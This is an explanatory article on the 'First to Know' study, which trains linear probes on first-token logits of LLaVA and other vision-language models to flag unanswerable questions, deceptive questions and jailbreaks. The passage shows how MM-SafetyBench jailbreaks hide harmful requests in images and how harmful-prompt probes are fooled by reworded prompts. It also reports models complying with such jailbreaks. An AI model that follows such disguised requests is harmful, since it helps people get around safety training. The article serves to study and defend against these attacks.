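# The "First to Know" study of first-token logits in vision-language models

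## What did the "First to Know" study measure?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer written prompts about pictures. LLaVA, an open-source family that first appeared in 2023, is a well-known example. Models of that generation tended to answer questions they should have challenged. If a user showed one a photo of two cats and asked "What are the three cats doing?", it might well describe three cats.

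Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, asked whether models in this position implicitly know that they are producing unsuitable content. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every possible first word of its reply. The researchers trained a simple classifier to sort requests using all of those scores at once, and they called what it picked up "hidden knowledge". They tried it mainly on questions that the photo cannot answer, on deceptive questions like the one about the cats, and on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The team, from the Australian National University and the company Seeing Machines, published the work at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision.

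### From a photo to 32,000 scores

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaVA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A photo contains no tokens, so LLaVA first has to convert it into a form that its language model can process. LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, starts with the image encoder of CLIP, an older model trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a grid of 576 patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small two-layer network then converts those vectors to the format that the language model uses for tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each converted vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), a layer-by-layer analysis of LLaVA.

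The image vectors and the tokens of the prompt now pass together through the language model's 32 layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per position, known as the hidden state at that position. The next word depends directly on just one of these vectors, the one at the end of the input after the final layer. Call it h. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

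ℓ = Wh

The result ℓ is a list of 32,000 raw scores, called logits. The first-token logits are the ones the model computes after processing the image and the prompt, before it writes anything.

To choose a word the model converts the logits to probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to 1. A sampling rule then picks a token. The simplest rule always picks the most probable one. The model adds the chosen token to its input and runs again to get the second token, repeating this process until it produces a special token that ends the reply.

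Under that simplest rule, the model picks the token with the highest first-token logit and discards the other scores. Zhao and colleagues point out that first tokens tend to be words like "the" or "1", which reveal nothing about whether the question made sense. They thought the other 31,999 scores might reveal more.

### Training the probe

The classifier is a linear probe: a linear classifier that researchers train on the internal values or logits of a frozen model. "Frozen" means that the vision-language model itself never changes. Zhao and colleagues ran each training example through the model, saved the first-token logits, attached a label such as "answerable" or "unanswerable", and fitted a logistic regression. It gives each logit a weight, adds up the weighted scores and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

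z = w·ℓ + b, and P(bad request) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For tasks with more than two classes, the team used a related linear method, Linear Discriminant Analysis.

A made-up vocabulary of four tokens is enough to see how this can work. Suppose the photo shows two cats and the model computes these logits for two questions:

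| Question | "The" | "A" | "Sorry" | "There" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the two cats doing? | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| What are the three cats doing? | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Softmax gives "The" a probability of 94% for the first question and 92% for the second, so both replies will very likely start with the same word, and that word alone would not tell a reader which question was asked. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) and b = −2.5 can separate the questions because it uses only the scores of the last two tokens, which the model was unlikely to write. For the honest question, z = 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the probe gives an 18% chance that the request is bad. For the deceptive one, z = 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the chance is 82%.

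A real probe is less tidy than this toy example, because it spreads its weights over 32,000 tokens and the largest weights need not fall on words with a sensible connection to refusing or correcting.

### What the logits can contain

In LLaVA-7B, all 32,000 logits are computed from the 4,096 numbers in h. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, give a short proof of the limit this creates. W has only 4,096 columns, and every logit vector is a weighted sum of those columns, so the logits always lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of the 32,000-dimensional space. The same limit applies widely, because language models with quite different internal designs share this last step, a single linear map followed by softmax (Godey and Artzi, 2026, *Lost in Backpropagation*). Finlayson and colleagues used the limit to estimate the hidden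 size of OpenAI's closed model gpt-3.5-turbo from its outputs, and also got about 4,096.

For the probe, the consequence takes one line of algebra. Substitute ℓ = Wh into the formula for z:

w·ℓ + b = w·(Wh) + b = (Wᵀw)·h + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on h, with weights Wᵀw. Any linear probe on the logits is therefore also a linear probe on the final hidden state, so the logits contain no linear signal that h lacks. If the columns of W are linearly independent, the reverse also holds, because any weighting of h corresponds to some weighting of the logits. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes consistent results from earlier research on text models, which showed that concepts such as the gender of the next word can be represented linearly in either the logits or the hidden state.

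The two probes can still score differently in practice. For deceptive questions the study had just 200 training examples, far fewer than the number of weights, so a great many different probes could fit the training set perfectly. Which one the software settles on can depend on whether it works with 32,000 coordinates or 4,096, particularly if it penalises large weights, as standard packages do by default. An appendix to the study has a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on the final-layer hidden state of the last input token, which is h, and found results usually comparable to those from the first-token logits, as the algebra would lead one to expect. (Other layers and later tokens are a separate matter.)

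### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

In the same appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the probe needs raw logits. Many commercial services instead return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the softmax outputs. Probes on log-probabilities did almost as well as probes on logits at several settings of the temperature, a number that divides all logits before softmax. Probes on plain probabilities did much worse.

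The first result follows from the formula. Taking the logarithm of softmax gives

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

so each log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token. The gaps between tokens survive intact. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) includes a proof of the matching fact about dimensions: log-probabilities span at most one dimension more than h does. In the toy example, the scores for "Sorry" and "There" add up to 1 for the honest question and 4 for the deceptive one, a gap of 3. In log-probabilities the gap is 2.95. Temperature only rescales the logits, which a probe can undo by rescaling its weights.

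Zhao and colleagues do not explain the second result, but the exponential in softmax is a likely cause, because it turns low scores into probabilities close to zero. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-probability goes up by 6.9, which a linear classifier can easily use. The probability itself rises by less than 0.000001. The classifier could only use that change with an enormous weight, and the few most probable tokens would outweigh it. In the toy example, softmax shrinks the gap of 3 to 0.025.

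Zhao and colleagues describe their method as needing only limited access to a model's internals, because log-probabilities are enough. That is true mathematically, but it is harder in practice because the method needs a score for every token and most services return only the top few. Finlayson and colleagues worked out ways to recover the full list through repeated queries. For a service with a 100,000-token vocabulary that returns five scores at a time, they estimated 20,000 queries per list, or about 800 after a large amount of preparatory querying. Open models provide the full logits directly, but they also provide the hidden states.

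### Models and prompts

The main experiments cover seven open-source models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter V2, MMGPT and MiniGPT-4. Zhao and colleagues chose them partly because other researchers had reported how readily they produce bad content. An appendix adds the newer LLaVA-NeXT in three sizes and Cobra, which uses a state space model instead of the usual transformer.

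The study put each question to the models in three styles. The first was just the original question. The second added a hint, for instance "When the provided information is insufficient, respond with 'Unanswerable'." The third asked whether the question could be answered from the image, or whether carrying out the instruction could cause harm, instead of asking for an answer. For deceptive questions, the second and third styles included a long checklist of things to compare with the image, such as the number of objects, their colours and the setting.

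The study also measured how well each model did without a probe. For the original questions, GPT-4 classified each reply as an attempt to answer or a refusal. For hinted prompts, a reply counted as a refusal if it began with the phrase supplied in the hint. For prompts that asked about the question itself, the appendix describes checking whether the reply began with "no". This is an odd fit for the VizWiz prompt, which asks for "Answerable" or "Unanswerable".

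The study's measures include AUC and attack success rate. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or deceptive prompts that a model or probe treats as ordinary requests.

### Building the datasets

The unanswerable questions come from VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people, each with a question that the photographer asked aloud. Some photos lack the detail needed to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues used the dataset without changing it.

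The other two needed more work because they contained only bad requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The jailbreaks come from *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), which covers thirteen scenarios that the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2 prohibit. Its 1,680 unsafe questions hide the harmful part in the image, while the text tells the model to find a phrase or activity there and then asks about "this activity". Each question has three versions of the image, one generated by Stable Diffusion, one showing the key phrase as text, and one combining the two. Zhao and colleagues kept only the combined images, which are usually the most effective at jailbreaking models.

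For safe counterparts, they first used ordinary questions from other benchmarks, but these looked so unlike the jailbreaks that telling the two apart was too easy. They then asked GPT-4 for safe questions on nine subjects, including health, finance and politics, and used the *MM-SafetyBench* procedure to convert them to the same format as the jailbreaks. This produced 200 items per subject, or 1,800 in all.

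The deceptive questions were modeled on MAD-Bench, which was not public at the time. Its makers had given GPT-4 the human-written captions of photos from COCO, a standard image collection, and asked for questions that contradict them, then filtered the 850 results by hand. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same prompts to make 1,000 deceptive questions of their own, though they do not mention filtering them by hand. GPT-4 also wrote 1,000 normal questions from COCO material.

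| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 20,523 | 4,319 (the validation set) |
| *MM-SafetyBench* with added safe items | 130 unsafe, 90 safe, plus 1,000 ordinary pairs from LLaVA's training data | 1,550 unsafe, 1,710 safe |
| Rebuilt MAD-Bench | 100 deceptive, 100 normal | 900 deceptive, 900 normal |

All three datasets have input labels, which describe the question as unanswerable, harmful or deceptive. The study set out to ask whether models know what they are *producing*, but a probe trained on these labels learns to sort questions and gets no information about replies. For example, the question about three cats is labelled "deceptive" whether LLaVA is misled by it or corrects it. The team used answer labels, which describe the model's reply (for example, as right or wrong), only in side experiments, chiefly one on maths problems.

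### Earlier probes on text models

Two groups had already found similar signals in models that handle only text. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three language models questions paired with passages that either did or did not answer them. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last-layer hidden state of the first generated token, using 400 examples of each kind. On ordinary prompts, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 across three datasets. The same kind of probe on the models' first layer, where a token's vector does not yet reflect the words around it, never scored above 48.4.

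They also tested whether the models used this signal. Erasing the relevant directions from the first-token representation of one model, Flan-UL2, lowered the model's own F1 score at spotting unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 31.2. A probe alone cannot provide this kind of evidence, because a hidden state can contain information that does not affect the output. Zhao and colleagues ran no comparable test on their vision-language models.

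Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, studied when such signals appear during training. They probed 360 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved during its initial training, for five properties of a sentence, including whether it was true and whether it was toxic. Accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off with some fluctuation, and the middle layers did best. Zhao and colleagues group this with Slobodkin's work as probing the first generated token, but Qian and colleagues probed the last token of the input sentence, and the model did not generate a reply.

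Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to images and a wider range of tasks, and compared the first token with later ones. They also probed logits instead of hidden states, which they present as a distinguishing feature of the study. Because the logits are a linear function of the hidden state (ℓ = Wh), this changes the access a researcher needs much more than it changes what a probe can find.

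## How well do first-token logits flag bad questions and wrong answers?

On all three main tests, the probe sorted requests much better than LLaVA's own replies did. Zhao and colleagues report these scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, when it received the original questions without hints:

| Test | Measure | LLaVA's reply | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz (unanswerable) | AUC | 60.89 | 90.05 |
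| *MM-SafetyBench* (jailbreaks) | AUC | 63.82 | 97.03 |
| *MM-SafetyBench* (jailbreaks) | Attack success | 70.80% | 7.00% |
| Rebuilt MAD-Bench (deceptive) | Attack success | 80.00% | 7.22% |

The probe's attack success rates measure how often it classified a bad request as an ordinary one. LLaVA did not write any new replies for this measurement. The study also gives attack success rates for classifiers trained on CLIP, which cannot write text, so the rates can only describe classifications. The results on deceptive questions also fit this reading. The probe's accuracy, F1 score and attack success rate there are all consistent with it missing 65 of the 900 deceptive questions and wrongly flagging 71 of the 900 normal ones.

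Similar arithmetic gives approximate error rates for the other tests. A LLaVA reply counts as "flagged" if GPT-4 judged it to be a refusal or a correction.

| Test | Bad requests flagged by LLaVA | Bad requests flagged by probe | Good requests flagged by LLaVA | Good requests flagged by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 34% | 69% | 12% | 10% |
| *MM-SafetyBench* | 29% | 93% | under 2% | 12% |
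| Rebuilt MAD-Bench | 20% | 93% | 10% | 8% |

The probe stopped most jailbreaks, but it also flagged about one in eight safe questions, while LLaVA itself almost never flagged any. On VizWiz, the probe missed nearly a third of the unanswerable questions.

### A trained classifier against an untrained reply

The probe was trained only to sort questions, using labelled examples (20,523 of them for VizWiz). LLaVA had neither the examples nor an instruction to sort, so some advantage for the probe is expected. About 68% of the VizWiz validation questions are answerable, so labelling every question "answerable" would give about 68% accuracy. LLaVA's replies do only slightly better, at roughly 70%. The probe reaches 83.31%, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the AUC scores suggest.

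The AUC scores exaggerate the gap between the probe and the models' replies because the two are scored differently. The probe's AUC comes from graded scores, but the AUC for LLaVA's replies to the original questions seems to come from GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts. With only two possible scores, AUC is the average of the share of bad questions caught and the share of good questions let through, which equals accuracy when a test has as many good questions as bad ones. On the deceptive questions, the replies' AUC is identical to their accuracy for LLaVA-13B (55.22), MMGPT (50.28) and MiniGPT-4 (55.44).

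If the probe were also scored from its verdicts alone, it would get about 79 on VizWiz instead of 90.05, and about 90 on MM-SafetyBench instead of 97.03. Both scores would still be well above LLaVA's 60.89 and 63.82.

### A badly placed threshold

Prompts about the question itself allow a fairer comparison, since they gave LLaVA the same task as the probe. For deceptive questions, the model had to reply "No" if anything in the question was inconsistent with the image. LLaVA-7B was 59.11% accurate, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all of its mistakes were deceptive questions it failed to flag. It objected to only 166 of the 900 deceptive questions and 2 of the 900 normal ones.

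For these prompts, Zhao and colleagues calculated the model's AUC from the probability of "No" as the first token, so this time both the model and the probe had graded scores. LLaVA's AUC was 91.25, against 96.91 for the probe. LLaVA usually gave "No" a higher probability after a deceptive question than after a normal one, even though it rarely answered "No".

Both can be true. Suppose LLaVA gives "No" a probability of 5% on every normal question and 30% on every deceptive one, with the rest going to "Yes". The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 100. But LLaVA would always say "Yes", the more likely answer, and its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%. Flagging every question where the probability of "No" is above, say, 15% would catch all the deceptive ones and no normal ones, without using the other tokens in the vocabulary.

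A better threshold would close an estimated three quarters of the 32-point gap in accuracy. This estimate assumes that the "No" scores for normal and deceptive questions follow two bell curves of equal width, in which case an AUC of 91.25 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% at the best threshold. The same formula predicts 91% for the probe, which matches its actual accuracy with this prompt. Results from the larger LLaVA-13B provide some support. Its AUC for "No" was slightly lower, at 90.81, but its accuracy was 84.28% because it answered "No" much more readily.

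Choosing a threshold also takes some labelled examples, but it requires fitting only one number instead of 32,000 weights. So for deceptive questions, most of the probe's improvement could have come from setting a threshold on a single score that LLaVA already computed.

The same explanation doesn't work for jailbreaks. When the prompt asked LLaVA-7B whether an instruction could cause harm, the AUC for "No" was 44.02, slightly worse than guessing, so moving the threshold would have helped little. The probe scored 96.69 on the same prompt. VizWiz falls in between, at 75.46 for "No" and 90.23 for the probe, though the VizWiz prompt didn't offer "No" as a reply.

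### Other prompts and models

The wording of the prompt had little effect on the probe. Across the three prompt styles, its AUC for LLaVA-7B stayed between 89.9 and 90.3 on VizWiz, between 95.8 and 97.1 on jailbreaks, and between 96.3 and 97.2 on deceptive questions. The wording affected LLaVA's behaviour far more. A hint that the instruction might be harmful cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 70.80% to 36.08% without any training.

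The pattern held across the other models. Probes did slightly better on LLaVA-13B than on the 7B version, with AUCs of 90.96, 97.83 and 98.32 on the original questions. Results were weaker in places for MMGPT and MiniGPT-4. The MMGPT probe still missed 16% of deceptive questions when the prompt included a hint, and the jailbreak AUC for MiniGPT-4 was 89.72 when the prompt asked directly about harm.

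Attack success should never be read alone, because a model can score well on it by rejecting safe questions too. Asked outright, LLaVA-13B let through only 7.14% of jailbreaks, about as few as the probe, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the safe questions. MiniGPT-4 let through none, because its replies to every question counted as objections. Its accuracy was therefore 47.55%, the share of unsafe questions in the test.

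In an appendix, the study reports that the probe also worked on Cobra, the model that is not a transformer, with AUCs of 86.82, 93.51 and 92.93. For LLaVA-NeXT, it reports only the improvement over the model's own AUC. The largest improvement was 62.81 points, for jailbreaks on the 34-billion-parameter version. Since AUC cannot exceed 100, the model's own AUC was at most 37.19, well below the 50 expected from guessing, so the size of the gain partly reflects a poor baseline.

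### Predicting wrong answers

In the mathematics test, the probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Because it uses answer labels, this test comes closest to the study's original question about what information models have about their own output. The published abstract from Zhao and colleagues describes the task as "indicating uncertainty in math solving", which could be misread as identifying problems that have no solution.

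The problems came from MathVista, a benchmark of 1,000 image-and-question pairs whose answers include multiple-choice options, whole numbers, decimals and lists. Each model answered all of them, and GPT-4 judged the answers using MathVista's official scripts. Because there were so few problems, the team used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the problems into ten parts, trained a logistic regression on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

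As a baseline, the "First to Know" study showed each model the problem again with its own answer and asked whether that answer was correct. It then trained two probes, one on the first-token logits from this self-evaluation and the other on the logits from just before the model began its original answer. In six models, the two probes performed about equally well, and both beat plain self-evaluation.

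This comparison is again between a trained classifier and an untrained reply, and a badly placed threshold could explain some of the difference. The tie between the probes is more informative. One of them had access to logits computed after the model had processed a finished answer, but it did almost no better. So the signal probably has more to do with the problem than with any particular mistake in the solution. A probe could predict some wrong answers just by recognising types of problem that the model often gets wrong. For example, multiple-choice questions are easier to guess correctly than questions that need an exact decimal.

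Cross-validation within MathVista can't show whether a probe would work on other mathematics problems. Later work on text models gives some reason to doubt that it would. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that probes could predict whether a model would answer correctly but generalised poorly to questions requiring mathematical reasoning.

### Missing objects and image labels

Zhao and colleagues also tried using the probe's output as the answer itself. POPE is a benchmark for object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture. It has 500 images from COCO, with six questions about each, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or "adversarially", from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent:

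| Training images | LLaVA, random | LLaVA, popular | LLaVA, adversarial | InstructBLIP, random | InstructBLIP, popular | InstructBLIP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model's reply) | 87.03 | 85.87 | 83.67 | 87.33 | 84.83 | 82.97 |
| 100 | 88.17 | 86.80 | 82.77 | 87.53 | 85.20 | 80.43 |
| 500 | 89.07 | 88.93 | 84.53 | 89.27 | 88.40 | 83.50 |
| 1,000 | 90.20 | 89.90 | 85.33 | 89.43 | 89.10 | 84.40 |

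The probe's gains are small. With 100 training images, it made both models less accurate on adversarial questions, and even with 1,000 images (6,000 questions), it raised accuracy on those questions by less than two points. The model's ordinary reply directly answers the question the probe has to settle and is already right more than 80% of the time, so a probe has much less to add than it does for jailbreaks.

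Image classification left more room for improvement. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them narrow, and a model may reply "dog" when the correct label is a breed. Earlier researchers asked a follow-up question and used CLIP to match the reply to the nearest category. Zhao and colleagues instead asked for a one-word label, saved the first-token logits and trained a Linear Discriminant Analysis classifier on 16 images per category. Accuracy rose from 57.12% to 67.62% for LLaVA and from 55.10% to 73.71% for InstructBLIP. Both remained below CLIP, which scored 76.20% without any training examples from the benchmark.

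The researchers take the remaining gap to mean that the vision-language models lose information needed for classification. They may be right, but 16 images per category is not much for fitting a classifier over 32,000 scores, and the information could be present in a form that a classifier can't learn to use from so few images. Mitra (2025) also skipped the written answer in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, but built classifiers from the outputs of attention heads (components inside each layer) instead of the final logits.

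### Fine-tuning and rival methods

Zhao and colleagues also used labelled examples to train the model itself, in two ways, with LLaVA-7B. In one, they fine-tuned the finished model for five epochs (passes through the data) on the combined training sets for all six tasks. In the other, they added those sets to LLaVA's original instruction data and repeated the instruction-tuning stage. Both versions used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

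Fine-tuning and the probe both improved LLaVA on every task, but the probe did better on five of the six. The abstract calls fine-tuning inferior without mentioning the exception, MathVista. The probe was also quicker to train and had far fewer trainable parameters, 32,001 for each two-class task.

The comparison between probing and fine-tuning was somewhat uneven, because each task had its own probe while one fine-tuned model had to learn all six tasks from a mixture containing more than 20,000 VizWiz examples and only 200 from the rebuilt MAD-Bench. The team did not fine-tune on each task separately because the smallest datasets would probably have led to severe overfitting. The results show that training a probe takes little compute and makes effective use of a small labelled dataset, but they don't establish how well LLaVA could have done with more examples or more careful tuning. Oddly,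 probes trained on the fine-tuned or retrained models usually did worse than probes on the original LLaVA.

An appendix compares the first-token probe with three other techniques for extracting knowledge from language models, using the prompts that ask about the question itself. The first-token probe had the highest AUC on all three main tests. Inference-time intervention, which uses labels to train probes on individual attention heads, came closest, with 87.73 on VizWiz, 96.51 on jailbreaks and 96.74 on deceptive questions. It was less than 0.2 points behind on the last two. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, scored only 65.34, 73.28 and 83.83. Having labels seems to matter much more than the choice between first-token logits and attention heads. In a small test of matching images with captions, the first-token probe scored only one or two points higher than LLaVA, and inference-time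 intervention was better at finding the right image.

### From a verdict to a reply

Zhao and colleagues used the probe's predictions to change how the reply begins. The model processes the image and prompt as usual, and the probe classifies the first-token logits. If the probe flags the request, the software replaces the model's first token with a prepared opening, such as "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". The model then continues from that opening as it would from its own words. The only extra computation is running the probe, which is a linear classifier.

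The study illustrates this with three examples. In one, LLaVA goes on to give a sensible reason why the photo can't answer the question. In another, the model describes the request as illegal but then starts to give instructions for the activity. In the third, MiniGPT-4 correctly declines a deceptive question about teddy bears but falsely says that no image was provided.

The failures are unsurprising, since the probe acts only once, before the reply starts. After the word "because", the model chooses tokens normally again, so it can drift back to the request, and it has to give a reason even if it can't identify the real one. At the error rates above, the model would also call about one in ten answerable VizWiz questions unanswerable and invent an explanation. Zhao and colleagues present the method as one possible application and did not measure how often the finished replies were safe or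 accurate.

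## Does the signal show that the model knows something?

A probe might score well because LLaVA has worked out that a request is bad, or just because the bad requests in a dataset look different from the good ones. Zhao and colleagues checked for the second possibility by training the same kind of classifier on embeddings from CLIP. An embedding is a vector that summarises an image or a piece of text. CLIP computes the two separately, so a probe on the text embedding has no information about the photo. The table gives AUC scores:

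| Input to the probe | VizWiz | *MM-SafetyBench* | Rebuilt MAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 80.03 | 85.66 | 49.79 |
| CLIP, text only | 71.64 | 95.76 | 92.10 |
| CLIP, both | 86.19 | 95.29 | 91.21 |
| LLaVA-7B, first-token logits | 90.05 | 97.03 | 97.19 |

The deceptive questions are the most worrying case. "What are the three cats doing?" is deceptive next to a photo of two cats and reasonable next to a photo of three, so a classifier given only the text should have to guess. Yet the text-only classifier scored 92.10. The image-only classifier was at chance, as expected, since both kinds of question came with photos from COCO.

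### Clues in the wording

The leak probably comes from how the team made the questions. They used separate prompts to have GPT-4 write the deceptive and normal ones. For the deceptive questions, they asked for ones that contradict a caption. For the normal questions, they gave examples such as "What is the cat doing?" and banned questions starting with "is" or "are". To contradict a photo, a question needs a false detail, which tends to make it more specific and sometimes a little odd. One deceptive question asks for the colour of "the green teddy bears sitting on the sled", which is strange even without the photo because the question contains its own answer.

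Zhao and colleagues found clues in the data that distinguish the jailbreaks from the safe questions. The attacks often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", which the safe questions lacked. The attack images showed illegal or harmful text and activities, and were usually darker. *MM-SafetyBench* is designed to hide the harmful part of each request in the image, but the text-only classifier missed 6.35% of the jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the probe on LLaVA (7.00%).

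The VizWiz scores are less suspicious. A blurred photo can make a question unanswerable, so the image alone gives a classifier some legitimate evidence of whether the question can be answered.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the hidden knowledge in the logits comes from CLIP. Knowledge about the text can't come from CLIP, because LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and processes the question with its own language model. A simpler explanation is that the datasets gave both models the same clues.

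LLaVA's probe still beat the best CLIP probe on all three tests, by 3.9 points on VizWiz, 1.3 on jailbreaks and 5.1 on deceptive questions, where it made half as many mistakes. Perhaps LLaVA was comparing the question with the photo, but its language model may also extract more from the wording than CLIP does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better language understanding explains the improvement. Running the LLaVA probe with the photos removed or swapped would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a test.

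The researchers acknowledge possible dataset bias in the abstract and call for datasets on which predictions from text alone or images alone would score close to chance. One suggestion is to pair two similar questions about the same image, only one of which is answerable.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes as a general rule that a probe on hidden states is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier using features of the prompt, such as its topic, length and keywords. According to the paper, most probing research omits this control, so Zhao and colleagues did better than most by including a comparison with CLIP. By this standard, though, their evidence is the lead of one to five points over CLIP, and the scores in the nineties count for much less.

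### Harmful prompts in text models

Work on text models shows that a probe can fail badly when familiar clues disappear. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the final-layer hidden state of the last input token. A model computes its first-token logits from this vector, h, so the setup is close to that of Zhao and colleagues.

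Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it fell sharply on new datasets. For example, the accuracy of a Gemma-3-4b probe trained with harmful prompts from the BeaverTailsEval dataset fell from 99.6% to 29.5% on the HarmBench dataset.

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so 29.5% is the share that the probe caught. A badly placed threshold could lower this figure but doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the same probe also flagged 15.4% of the harmless prompts in a dataset called Dolly. A version trained on different harmful prompts flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 9.4% of Dolly, so it was slightly more likely to flag a harmless prompt than a harmful one.

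Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on familiar data. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

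These are failures of the probes, and the models may still have had the relevant information. The probes weren't trained to ignore sentence structure, because their training data contained no harmless prompts written like the harmful ones. When the researchers asked three of the models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on four datasets, including HarmBench. The evidence is weaker for LLaVA-7B, whose score for "No" was no better than guessing when the prompt asked directly about harm.

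The vision-language probe has some of the same weaknesses. It is also a simple classifier on the model's final output, and its training and test jailbreaks come from a single benchmark with recognisable stock phrases. The added safe questions share the jailbreaks' format, which prevents the probe from separating the two by format alone. But Zhao and colleagues did not test the probe on a second collection of jailbreaks or on harmless rewrites of the attacks, so it is unclear whether it would fail in the same way.

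### Information the answer doesn't need

Even a probe that passed those tests would show only that the information had reached the logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) found that logits contain plenty of information that has no bearing on the reply. They showed vision-language models pictures of simple coloured shapes and asked for one-word replies to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to recover properties of the object from the highest first-token logits.

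A probe given only Qwen3-VL-8B's top two logits, in practice those for "Yes" and "No", recovered the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.14, barely above the 0.12 from guessing. Accuracy rose to 0.84 with roughly 30 to 40 logits, and to 0.85 with twice as many, which was as good as the best hidden layer.

Some of that could come from the text, because many questions named the colour. However, the probes could also recover properties the question left out, such as the object's size or material, though less accurately. The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO and tested whether a probe could detect a person when the question was about something else. Accuracy was at chance with the top two logits, 0.73 with about 70, and 0.92 with several hundred.

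A person in the background of a photo doesn't determine whether the photo also shows a bicycle. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that details of this kind do not in practice change the probability of a "yes" or "no". So a probe can find information in the logits that does not affect the answer, and the information that a question is deceptive could also have no effect.

The same can happen with information needed for a correct answer. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models missed almost every case of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, even though a linear probe on their last layer could detect the condition with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75.

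### What "knows" could require

It helps to separate several things that people might mean when they say that a model knows a question is bad:

- The information is present, so a classifier can recover it.
- It generalises to new data, where the old clues are missing.
- It concerns the model's own answer as well as the question.
- It affects behaviour, so that changing the information would change the reply.

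Zhao and colleagues show that information is present, although the CLIP results leave open how much of it is more than a clue in the data. They did not test whether their probes generalise to other datasets or whether the signal affects LLaVA's replies. Whether it concerns the model's own answer depends on the labels used in training:

| Task | What the label describes | Type of label |
|---|---|---|
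| VizWiz | Whether the photo can answer the question | Input |
| *MM-SafetyBench* | Whether the request is harmful | Input |
| Rebuilt MAD-Bench | Whether the question contradicts the photo | Input |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the photo | Input |
| ImageNet | What the main object is | Input |
| MathVista | Whether the model's answer is right | Answer |

So only the maths test bears on what a model knows about its own answers.

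Even with an answer label, a probe may not be detecting self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is generally weak on history but can answer questions about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that has only learned to predict failure on history questions would be wrong about the Lincoln questions. It could still do well on average, and so could a maths probe that recognises difficult types of problem.

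Better data also wouldn't let a first-token probe detect a particular mistake. The probe can only predict how likely the model is to succeed. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, choosing its words with some randomness, and gets it right once and wrong once. The first-token logits are identical both times because the model computes them before it writes anything, so the probe must give both answers the same score. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to probes on the last token of a prompt.

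### The case for hidden knowledge

The best evidence that models know more than they write comes from comparing different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four text models to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They then generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Clues in the question can't help with this choice, since they are the same for all 30 answers.

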